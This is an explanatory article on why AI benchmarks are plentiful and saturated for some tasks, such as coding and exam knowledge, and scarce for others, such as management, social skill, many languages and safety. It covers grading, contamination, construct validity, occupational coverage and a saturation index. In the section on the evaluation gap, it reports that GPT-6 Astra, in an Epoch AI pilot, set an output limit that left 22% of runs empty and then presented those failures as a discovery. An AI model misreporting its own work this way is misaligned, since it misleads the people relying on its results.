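# Why AI benchmarks are plentiful and saturated for some tasks and scarce for others

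## What a benchmark is, and how one can be saturated or missing

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Most of these models today are language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it and that now also write software, read images and operate computers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new model. Companies and governments also base decisions about releasing models partly on tests of what those models can do, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts.

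There are many benchmarks for programming, mathematics and exam knowledge, and the best models often tie on them. But there are few good ones for management, social skill, long projects and several properties that matter for safety.

### From task to score

A benchmark is made up of items, each a single question or task. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One of its high-school mathematics items uses invented units. Four daps equal seven yaps, five yaps equal three baps, and the model has to find how many daps equal 42 baps. The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30.

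The researchers gave this puzzle to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Their prompt began with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by two solved questions to show the format, the puzzle, and "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities of only four continuations, the letters A to D, and took the most likely one as the model's answer. A program then compares that letter with the answer key, which the benchmark's makers fix in advance. The correct answer here is C, since 42 baps are 70 yaps and 70 yaps are 40 daps. The score is the percentage of the 14,079 test questions on which the model's answer matches the key.

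The grader is the program, person or other model that decides how good an answer is. MMLU's grader is a few lines of code, which work without any knowledge of the subjects tested, such as law or medicine. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the multiple-choice format because it is simple to score. They wrote that free text is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard metric.

An item for an agent, a model that acts in steps and uses tools such as a browser or a command line, needs much more setup. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks on ordinary desktop software. One task is to delete the cookies that Amazon has stored in a web browser. The item starts with a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset to an exact earlier state, and a configuration file opens the programs and files the task requires. The agent receives the instruction and a view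 of the screen. It replies with an action, such as a click at a given pixel, sees the changed screen, and continues until it declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps (15 in the original experiments). A script specific to this item then fetches the cookie data from the virtual machine and checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone. If they are, the agent scores 1. Some tasks give a fraction for partial success.

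The script checks only the end state, not the steps the agent took to reach it. Some earlier benchmarks accepted only one solution for each task, so they marked down agents that found another correct one. The improvement took more labour from Xie and colleagues: nine of them prepared the starting states and checking scripts by hand, and the 369 tasks needed 134 different checking functions.

Many other grading methods fall between checking a letter and running a custom script. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the methods behind the firm's composite ranking of models. Several of the ranking's tests use a language model as the grader (an "LLM judge"). The judge often uses a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria for one piece of work. The best scores below are those that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 27 October.

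| Benchmark | Items | What the model hands in | Grader | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | Answer to an expert-level question | Language model compares it with the key | 68% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | Scientific work done at a command line | Set of tests, all of which must pass | 63% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | Change to an existing software project | Tests, and a rubric that a language model applies | 46% |
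| GDP.pdf | 100 | Written answer about a long document | Rubric that a language model applies; one missed criterion fails the item | 33% |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | Files for a multi-week office project | Comparison of pairs of models' work, partly by rubric | 1812 (a relative rating) |

### What a score can and cannot mean

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. Guessing would give 25%. Comparing the model with people requires a human baseline, the result that people with stated skills get on the same items under stated conditions. MMLU came with two very different ones. Untrained workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, got 34.5%, less than GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get 89.8%, about twice GPT-3's score, but they didn't test a panel of experts. They used the marks of exam candidates at the 95th percentile where they could find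 them and made an educated guess elsewhere.

MMLU also shows how test items, or close copies of them, can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. Students gathered its questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam, and the finished test was then posted online. Language models learn from text on the internet, and a model trained on the puzzle about daps and its solution can answer from memory without the grader being able to tell. The availability of the questions online doesn't establish how much contamination has raised any particular model's score. Test makers have responded by keeping questions or answers private, and evaluations that do this now carry 60% of the weight in Artificial Analysis's ranking.

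Even a test whose questions are kept secret can mislead if it doesn't measure the ability its makers say it measures. The degree to which it does is called construct validity. Multiple-choice tests are an obvious worry because a model can sometimes reach the right option by a shortcut. Bengio and colleagues list such inflated scores among the main weaknesses of current benchmarks. *TerminalWorld* (2026) similarly argues that the tasks in tests of command-line agents often differ from software developers' everyday work, so a high score may be poor evidence of competence at that work. The paper's own benchmark competes with those tests, so its makers have an interest in the criticism, but the criticism is reasonable.

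*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measures one such mismatch using 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to succeed every time, over repeated tries and close variants of the same prompt. The single-try score fairly measures whether a model can usually do these tasks, but overstates how reliably it does them.

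### From ImageNet to Humanity's Last Exam

Benchmarks have steered AI research as well as measured it. In 2012 a neural network with eight layers beat all rivals at ImageNet, a contest in classifying images, and started what Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes as a deep learning revolution. Language benchmarks followed. GLUE, a collection of language tasks, appeared in 2018, and models passed the human level within a year. They passed it about as quickly on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to cover the specialist knowledge that these tests left out, and expected it to stay useful for a long time. It stayed useful longer than its predecessors, but by January 2026 models were scoring above 90% on it, too high to tell the best ones apart, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors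 (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

Humanity's Last Exam replaced them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Another hard test, GPQA Diamond, consists of graduate-level science questions that are meant to be hard to answer with a web search. On 4 September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its ranking because it considered the test saturated. In late October the firm also replaced the original Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions. On that version Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 64%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 60% and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 37%. The top two differed only on the knowledge half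 of the test, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%; both scored 78% on the reasoning half.

Other difficult tests are already saturated. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (cybersecurity).

### Four states of a capability

Suppose someone wants to know which of today's best models is strongest in a particular capability. How much benchmarks can help depends on which of four states that capability is in.

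It may be tested well, meaning that a benchmark with good construct validity exists and the leading models get different scores on it. Scientific work at a command line comes close. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, Claude Opus 5.5 59%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 34% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 20%. The test has only 70 tasks, so the four-point gap between the top two is about three tasks, and the test distinguishes them from the other models more reliably than from each other. Validity is harder to establish than a spread of scores. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch AI's reviewers rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and lacked the information to reach a verdict on four more. Eight reviews are too few to estimate a rate for the field, but they give little reason to assume that benchmarks are valid.

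A capability may have only a saturated benchmark, one on which the best models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Benchmarks of graduate-level science questions, such as GPQA Diamond, are now saturated.

A benchmark may also measure something other than the task of interest. MMLU has a section on professional law, but choosing among four answers when all the relevant facts are given is a different skill from advising a client who has left out many of them.

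Finally, there may be no benchmark at all. This was true of much specialist knowledge before 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that models were already training on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but that existing benchmarks assessed little of the specialised material in them. Their benchmark, MMLU, tested that knowledge, and within about five years models had improved enough to saturate it.

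A saturated benchmark is no more useful than a missing one for comparing the best models. If two models both score 98% on a test of legal knowledge, the first may still know slightly more than the second, or much less, about harder areas of law that the test doesn't cover. The scores don't help a reader choose between them. A saturated benchmark can still show that both models have passed a certain level, rank weaker models, and date the progress. But forty saturated benchmarks distinguish a field's best models no better than none would, so the number of benchmarks in a field is a poor guide to what anyone can measure there. A benchmark that measures something other than the intended ability can do more harm than a saturated or missing one, because readers may mistake its ranking for a ranking of that ability.

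### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, the "evaluation gap", in which a model's performance in pre-release tests "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They find that benchmarks often seem to overstate how useful a model will be, since real tasks are messier than test items. To show that benchmarks can also miss risks, they cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Another study they cite, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, found clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses from models with strong scores.

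More recent evidence on utility comes from Epoch AI, whose staff tested models on their own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but the researchers would still have sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models under study. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round in which no model met the employee standard. The two models at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results also fell short, so leading the index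 did not mean doing acceptable work on these tasks. The tasks came from one small employer, and the first set leaned towards failure because the team had removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 could already do.

The evaluation gap exists mostly because benchmarks measure something other than what their readers want to know, so it can be wide even in a field with many benchmarks. Hong and colleagues trace it to three habits: benchmark makers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do instead of what people can do, they often keep to tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models specifically for the test. Ease of grading seems to help explain why some tasks have benchmarks and others don't. Training for the test seems to help explain why scores reach the ceiling early, and setting difficulty by earlier models could affect both. The causes that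 explain where benchmarks exist may therefore differ from those that explain how long they last, and each set has to be identified separately.

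## Which tasks have benchmarks: counts by occupation, skill and language

To find out which tasks lack benchmarks, researchers need a list of tasks compiled independently of benchmarks. One such list is O\*NET, a US government database that divides work in the United States into 1,016 occupations and describes the duties of each (accountants, for example, prepare adjusting journal entries). Researchers can match benchmark items to this list to measure coverage, the share of the listed work that benchmarks test at all. They can also check whether the number of items on each kind of work is related to the number of people who do it.

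*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the work people do. It includes only benchmarks that test agents in an interactive environment and have at least some tasks that correspond to real work. OSWorld qualified, as did SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported problems in existing software projects. MMLU and other tests that consist only of questions don't meet these criteria.

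### Matching benchmark tasks to jobs

The researchers arranged the government's entries into two lists. The first groups work into 23 job families, or "domains", such as management or legal work, then into single occupations and their duties, including 5,806 that involve a computer. The second has 41 skills used in many jobs, such as getting information or guiding and motivating subordinates.

Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to do the matching, giving it the text of each benchmark task with the two lists and asking for every entry the task involved. One task in the paper, reproduced in The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, is to check how a company has categorised its expenses. It counts once under business and financial operations and once under office and administrative support. GPT-5 found at least one valid domain for 91.2% of the tasks and at least one valid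 skill for 95.5%.

Many of the 72,342 tasks are near-repeats, so running all of them through the model would have been expensive and added little. Three benchmarks hold 68% of the total: ColBench has 20,020 tasks, WorkArena 16,833 and WebShop 12,251. The researchers drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five and stopped when further batches added almost nothing new to the coverage of the lists. This left 10,288 tasks, with 860 from ColBench and 300 from each of the other two, so the three made up 14% of the sample. To check whether the order of drawing mattered, the researchers shuffled the sampled tasks 500 times and reapplied the stopping rule, and the results barely changed.

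Wang and colleagues give two accounts of how people then checked the model's labels, and they don't quite match. In the main text, two people reviewed 90 randomly chosen examples, and agreement with the model was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with 92% of the domain labels and 93% of the skill labels. But the students were grading labels that GPT-5 had already chosen, and a person may accept a label as reasonable even if they probably wouldn't have chosen it themselves. Some tasks also have no obvious domain. Building a music recommendation system, for instance, could count as media work or computer work.

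### Which jobs and skills the benchmarks test

Computer and mathematical work has the most mapped examples, with 8,622, according to the chart that The Decoder describes. That is 45% of the total of 19,179, which is more than the number of sampled tasks because most tasks count in more than one domain.

Three other domains have few benchmark examples, although most of their work is done on computers. The researchers estimate that management is 88% digital, but it has 1.4% of the examples (about 270). Legal work is 70% digital and has 0.3% (about 60), and architecture and engineering is 71% digital and has 0.7% (about 130). The digital percentages are rough because a language model labelled each duty as digital or physical, and the human check didn't cover those labels. Still, they are high enough that physical work probably doesn't explain the shortage of benchmarks in these fields.

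A domain's over-representation ratio is its share of benchmark examples divided by its share of employment, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. Computer and mathematical work accounts for 8,622 of the 19,179 examples, or 45%. Its share of employment is 3.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data tables for the overview of May 2024 occupational employment and wages*. Its ratio is therefore about 13.

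| Domain | Share of mapped examples | Share of US jobs, May 2024 | Over-representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 45% | 3.4% | 13 |
| Office and administrative support | 17% | 11.8% | 1.4 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.4 |
| Legal | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| Management | 1.4% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

Benchmarks test office and administrative support, the largest occupational group in the country, slightly more than its size would suggest. So not all white-collar work outside software is neglected.

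The count for office work, 3,186 examples, comes from *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study. It also lists 676 examples for management, which would be 3.5% of the total rather than the paper's 1.4%, and would raise the ratio for management from 0.2 to 0.5. Management is under-represented either way, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

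Managers in the United States together earn about $1.3 trillion a year, more than twice the $564 billion earned by computer and mathematical workers, so low economic value doesn't explain the gap either. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to convenience, saying that benchmark makers prefer tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results. This explanation is plausible but can't be tested by counting examples.

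Benchmarks are just as unevenly spread across skills. Most of the benchmark effort goes to two of the 41 skills, getting information and working with computers, and working with computers alone has 6,840 examples. To compare this with the labour market, the researchers weighted the number of workers in each occupation by how important the skill is to that occupation. By this measure, getting information makes up 3.1% of employment and working with computers 2.4%. The paper gives their combined share as under 5%, but the two figures add up to 5.5%. These percentages reflect how much a skill matters relative to the other 40, not how many people use it, since nearly everyone gets information at work.

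The benchmarks rarely test skills that involve other people. According to The Decoder, they contain no examples of guiding and motivating subordinates or of developing teams. Only two of the 43 benchmarks focus on social interaction, and they contribute 340 of the 10,288 sampled tasks. Most jobs involve dealing with colleagues, customers or a boss, so this gap affects far more workers than the shortage of legal tasks does.

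### Why the employment shares disagree

The ratio of 13 depends on a different employment share from the one in the paper. Wang and colleagues put computer and mathematical work at 7.6% of US employment, and their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, puts the remaining 92.4% in other occupations. The official share was 3.4% in May 2024, the year of the researchers' data, and was still 3.4% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026).

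The two sources agree on the number of workers. The paper's chart shows 5.2 million people in computer and mathematical jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023) counted 5.0 million two years earlier, also 3.4% of employment. The difference in percentages must therefore come from the total, since 5.2 million is 3.4% of about 153 million but 7.6% of only about 68 million.

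One possible cause is double counting when occupations are matched. The government's database splits some official occupations into several, so a careless match could count the same jobs more than once. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that there is no single right way to match the two lists. But the chart's figures for office work (18.2 million) and management (11 million) agree with the official shares, and double counting on the scale needed would probably have distorted those figures too.

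More likely, 7.6% is a share of digital work only. The researchers estimated how much of each occupation is digital and weighted its employment by that proportion. A total of around 68 million is plausible for the digital part of all American work, but this is a guess, and the paper presents 7.6% as a share of total employment. Using 7.6% lowers the over-representation ratio from 13 to 5.9. If the guess is right, 5.9 may be the fairer number, because nearly all the agents in these benchmarks work on computers and can't be expected to do physical work such as cooking or driving.

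### How much the count can support

A bigger problem with the ratio is that GPT-5 seems to have often counted using a computer as computer and mathematical work. If each task counts at most once per domain, as the paper's formula implies, the 8,622 examples in this domain make up 84% of all the sampled tasks. But the paper's eight software engineering benchmarks supply only 2,572 of the sampled tasks, and its eight science benchmarks another 1,205. At least 4,845 of the examples must therefore have come from other benchmarks, mostly tests of web browsing and office software.

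This casts doubt on the paper's description of the domain as mainly programming tasks. A stricter count would include only tasks from the software engineering group, which make up 25% of the sample. Dividing that by the 3.4% share of employment gives a ratio of 7.4. Software is still heavily over-represented, but the ratio is about half the headline figure.

Sampling cut most large benchmarks to about 300 tasks each, so a few huge, automatically generated ones are less likely to dominate the count. The sampling also means that the count now mainly reflects how many benchmarks people have built for each kind of work, and a test that every developer reports can weigh the same as one that hardly anyone runs.

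None of these counts reflects quality, and the coverage figures are especially generous. The 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the domain list and 85.4% of the skill list. Every domain percentage in the paper is a multiple of one twenty-third, so the researchers seem to have counted a job family as covered if a single task touched it, and 56.5% means 13 of 23 families. By this standard, the Remote Labor Index covers five families with the nine tasks it contributes, which are too few to show much about those families. The broadest benchmark, *GDPval* by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, covers 11 families with 220 tasks. Its breadth is better supported because they built it from the work of professionals in 44 occupations.

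Most of the work in a field may be untested even if the field has many benchmarks. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, argue that labels such as "legal" or "healthcare" are too broad to describe what a benchmark measures, because each field contains many different activities. They sorted 12,464 duties from the same government database into 18 activities found across occupations, including analysis, inspection, advising and coordination. Benchmarks often test only a substitute for these activities. For example, a coordination benchmark may test whether a model can produce a schedule, when the actual job is to get several people with conflicting constraints to work together.

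Software engineering has the same problem, although it has more benchmarks than any other profession in the sample. An agent succeeds on a SWE-bench item if its code change passes the item's tests. As Hua and colleagues point out, the score doesn't separately measure whether the agent can clarify what a customer wants, review a colleague's code or plan a release. A count of examples would include SWE-bench's tasks under software engineering but wouldn't show these gaps.

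Two objections suggest that the imbalance matters less than it appears to. The first is that software skill is useful in other fields. An agent that can program can also automate an accounts department's reports or analyse a hospital's waiting times. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that general programming tests miss much of what is particular to each field. For example, an agent could write faultless code for the accounts department but apply the wrong tax rule.

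The second objection is that the study left out every benchmark that isn't for agents. MMLU and many other tests consist of single questions on specialist subjects, including law, so legal work has more benchmarks than a share of 0.3% suggests. The researchers note that fields with few agent tasks often have good tests of simpler subtasks. But most of a lawyer's job goes beyond answering such questions, and companies would use agents for it. The list of 43 also dates from early 2026 and doesn't include the office projects of AA-Briefcase.

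The evidence that some kinds of work are neglected is stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio. Broad labelling would inflate the count for computer work, but it wouldn't remove tasks from management or law, because GPT-5 could give one task several labels. The finding that social skills are neglected is firmer still, because adding question-and-answer tests would add few tasks in which an agent has to persuade a colleague or lead a team. Physical work is harder to judge. The study includes only two benchmarks for it, partly because many robotics tests set goals with images instead of written instructions, and the researchers advise caution about physical domains.

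### From jobs to mental abilities

Researchers were mapping benchmarks to work before today's agents existed. In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) linked 328 benchmarks to 59 work tasks and 119 occupations. Few benchmarks at the time resembled anyone's job, and many were games or collections of labelled images, so the researchers made the links through 14 cognitive abilities, such as planning, visual processing and communication.

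A panel of six people marked by hand which abilities each work task strictly requires, looked at one another's answers, and then marked the tasks again. An ability counted if at least two of the six had marked it. Calculating prices or budgets needed only one ability, quantitative and logical reasoning. Resolving conflicts and negotiating needed seven, including planning, emotional self-control and the ability to model other people's minds. AI specialists then marked which abilities each benchmark requires.

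Tolan and colleagues found that AI research was most intense in some abilities that account for comparatively little human labour, such as processing images and sound. So benchmarks were already out of proportion to human work five years before the agent study, but the surplus was in vision and hearing rather than in software, where it is now. The surplus can evidently shift between subjects within a few years.

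Google DeepMind has since drawn up its own list of abilities for a different purpose, which is to compare AI with the full range of human thinking. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that can match people's cognitive capabilities. Its framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

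They find useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but large gaps in four areas:

- **Metacognition:** knowing about one's own thinking and controlling it, for example by noticing that an answer is probably wrong.
- **Attention:** focusing on the relevant part of a scene, a thought or a task.
- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge or skill through experience, study or instruction.
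- **Social cognition:** interpreting social information and responding appropriately.

*Measuring progress toward AGI*, Google's blog post accompanying the framework, announced a contest to design tests for these four abilities and for executive functions.

The format of an ordinary benchmark shows the gap in learning. In MMLU, the model answers each question separately and can't use what it worked out on one question to answer the next. The score can measure what the model already knows, but not how quickly it would learn a new employer's procedures.

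This list of gaps rests on weaker evidence than the occupational map. Burnell and colleagues name a few benchmarks for the well-covered faculties but give no count to support the gaps, so the list is a judgement by specialists who were about to commission new tests. They also say that some human faculties may not matter for AI systems. The ten faculties don't include a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, and these need separate tests.

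Both maps, though, show few benchmarks for social ability. The agent study started from the duties of American workers and the framework from psychology and neuroscience, so the shared gap is unlikely to be just a result of how one of them drew its categories. The two findings also help explain each other. A manager needs social cognition to see that a team has stopped trusting its leader, so a field with few tests of that ability will struggle to test management.

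### Languages

Coverage also varies by language. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that presented benchmarks, excluding benchmarks only in English. English was still the most common language, with nearly 1,000 appearances, presumably because so many multilingual benchmarks include it. Chinese, Spanish, French and German were also among the most common.

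*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 51 multilingual benchmarks, which draw on 242 datasets in 219 languages. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets. The paper reports that 36% of the languages appear in only one, which would be about 79 languages, but elsewhere it gives the number as 48, which is 22%. Either way, dozens of languages depend on a single dataset, with no second one to reveal whether it has errors or has leaked into a model's training data.

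Many of the languages counted also have tests for only a few kinds of task. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted the datasets into 15 kinds. The ten languages with the most digital text and data have tests for a median of 14 kinds. The 160 languages with the least typically have tests for one to three, often translation and classifying texts by topic or sentiment. In the group with the least digital text and data of all, coding, safety and instruction following each make up about 1% of the tests.

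Safety tests are rare in every language. The researchers found only about 25 combinations of a dataset and a language that tested for safety or toxic output, nearly all of them in better-resourced languages. These benchmarks therefore provide almost no information about how a model responds to a dangerous request in a language with little digital text.

The two surveys seem to disagree about translation. Wu and colleagues found that 61.4% of benchmarks contained original material in their own languages, while Uppadhyay and colleagues found that 56% of the material they examined was translated from English. Much of the difference probably comes from what each survey counted. Wu and colleagues' older survey counted each benchmark once. The newer survey counted every pairing of a dataset with a language, so an English benchmark translated into 40 languages added 40 pairings, while one written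 in Swahili added one. Translations dominate counts of this kind because translating is the cheap way to cover many languages.

Translating a benchmark also produces a weaker test. The translated questions can still be about American subjects, such as US tax law. Wu and colleagues compared benchmark results with people's judgements of the same models. For Chinese, a benchmark built from local material had a correlation of 0.68 with those judgements, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated equivalents.

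The subjects of the older survey's multilingual benchmarks follow what is freely available online. News supplied 17% of them, social media 13.3% and Wikipedia 9.6%. Health supplied 4.5% and law 3.8%, even though errors in those fields can do more harm. Legal work was also scarce in the agent benchmarks.

Machine translation has tests in a very large number of languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) presents a translation system whose three test collections cover more than 1,600 languages, several times the 219 in the survey of multilingual benchmarks. Most of that coverage comes from the Bible, which provides tests for 1,561 language varieties, 1,289 of them with very few digital resources. Because the Bible had already been translated, an existing translation of a verse can serve as the answer key for that verse. No comparable text covers medical advice or customer complaints in over a thousand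 languages, and a model's score on scripture is poor evidence of how well it would translate either.

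## How a benchmark stops separating the best models

A leaderboard doesn't always show when the best models are tied. If one model scores 92% and another 89%, the first may be better, or the test may happen to contain more questions that suit it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents an index of how hard it is to tell the top models apart and applies it to 60 text-based benchmarks. It rates 29 of them (48%) as having high or very high saturation, though that number depends heavily on one choice in the index's formula.

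### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are statistically inseparable but still well short of the benchmark's ceiling.

The index needs the scores of the first- and fifth-placed models, s₁ and s₅, written as fractions, and the number of items, n. There are three steps:

1. Estimate how far chance alone could move the gap between the two scores. This is the standard error, SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff], where n_eff is an "effective" number of items.
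2. Divide the gap by the standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
3. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: S = exp(−R²). Identical scores give an S of 1, and S falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise.

An S below 0.01 counts as very low saturation, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, and 0.9 or above as very high.

In the textbook formula, n_eff is n. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n, so a test with 1,000 items counts as if it had about 32. The benchmarks they study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. They argue that using the full n would give the largest tests standard errors so small that the tests would look artificially unsaturated.

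Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, the first-placed model scores 92% and the fifth scores 89%. If the square root of the number of items is used as the sample size, the standard error is 7.4 percentage points. The three-point gap is 0.41 times that, so S is 0.85, which is high. For the same scores, using all 1,000 items as the sample size gives a standard error of only 1.3 points. The gap is then 2.29 times the standard error, and S is about 0.005, which is very low.

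By the usual statistical standard, a gap larger than 1.96 textbook standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance, so the first model in this example is probably better than the fifth. The textbook formula may even overstate the noise, because it treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. They answer the same questions and often miss the same ones, so some of the noise cancels out when their scores are compared.

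There is still a reasonable case for discounting large tests, because scores also vary with the wording of the prompt, the settings of the grader and mistakes in the answer key, and adding items doesn't necessarily reduce that variation. A test with 300,000 items is therefore less precise than the textbook formula implies. But Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root as a compromise between using the full size of a test and ignoring size, rather than deriving it from a measurement of this extra noise.

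### How many benchmarks are saturated

The researchers checked how much their choices mattered by recalculating the index for all 60 benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the benchmarks kept the same order.

| Change to the formula | Rank correlation with the original | Benchmarks that keep their category |
|---|---|---|
| n_eff = n instead of √n | 0.92 | 18.3% (11 of 60) |
| n_eff = 1, which ignores test size | 0.88 | 23.3% (14 of 60) |
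| Third-placed model instead of fifth | 0.92 | 48.3% (29 of 60) |

The index is therefore fairly dependable for deciding which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but not whether either is "highly" saturated. The headline count of 29 in 60 depends on that second judgement. Using the full test size lowers the index of every benchmark whose top scores differ, so the count could only stay at 29 or fall. Ignoring test size could only leave the count the same or raise it.

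Akhtar and colleagues point out that most benchmarks move only to a neighbouring category, but some move further. The paper gives detailed figures for five benchmarks, and the last column below shows the index recalculated with the full n.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | S with √n | S with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
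| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

The full n doesn't give a sensible count either, at least with these categories. The top five models on Math-500, a set of competition math problems, all scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. That gap is five questions, or 1.4 textbook standard errors, which is well within chance. Yet the recalculated index puts Math-500 in the "low" category, because a benchmark counts as highly saturated only when the gap is under about 0.6 standard errors. The full n would therefore miss some benchmarks that no longer separate the top models, while the square root probably flags some that still do. The study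 supports the claim that the top models are bunched together on many popular benchmarks, but the figure of "nearly half" depends on where the researchers set the cutoffs.

Some of the 29 may also be stagnated instead of saturated. The formula uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so it can give a high value at any level of performance. LiveBench has the highest index of the five, although its top models were tied at only about 79% and a better model could still break the tie. In slides presenting the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example of a benchmark where a breakthrough in model design can end stagnation.

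The count is also dated, since the leaderboards quoted in the paper feature models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4. FrontierMath was among the 60 benchmarks, and even its hardest tier is now saturated. The sample consists mostly of tests that appeared in at least five reports from major developers, so it describes popular benchmarks rather than benchmarks in general.

An older survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), was much larger but used a looser measure. It collected results from 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision, about half of which had results from three or more dates. For 654 benchmarks with a long enough history, an algorithm sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. In 460 the record kept rising, in 378 it rose early and then levelled off, and in 241 it stayed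 flat and then jumped.

About a third of the curves had therefore levelled off years before most of the models in the newer study existed. But a curve can flatten because models have reached the benchmark's ceiling, because technical progress has stalled, or because researchers have lost interest in the test. Ott and colleagues estimate that their data contained only about a third of all record-setting results, and a missing record can make a rising curve look flat. The 241 late jumps suggest that some plateaus are temporary.

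### Which benchmarks last longer

Akhtar and colleagues had 23 researchers record the properties of each benchmark, and then tested six common beliefs about what makes a benchmark saturate.

| Property | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Age and popularity | Under 24 months old; over 60 months old | 42.9% and 54.5% saturated; the trend with age isn't statistically significant, and popularity adds nothing reliable once age is taken into account |
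| Access to the test data | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| Answer format | 28 closed (such as multiple choice), 31 open | No meaningful difference |
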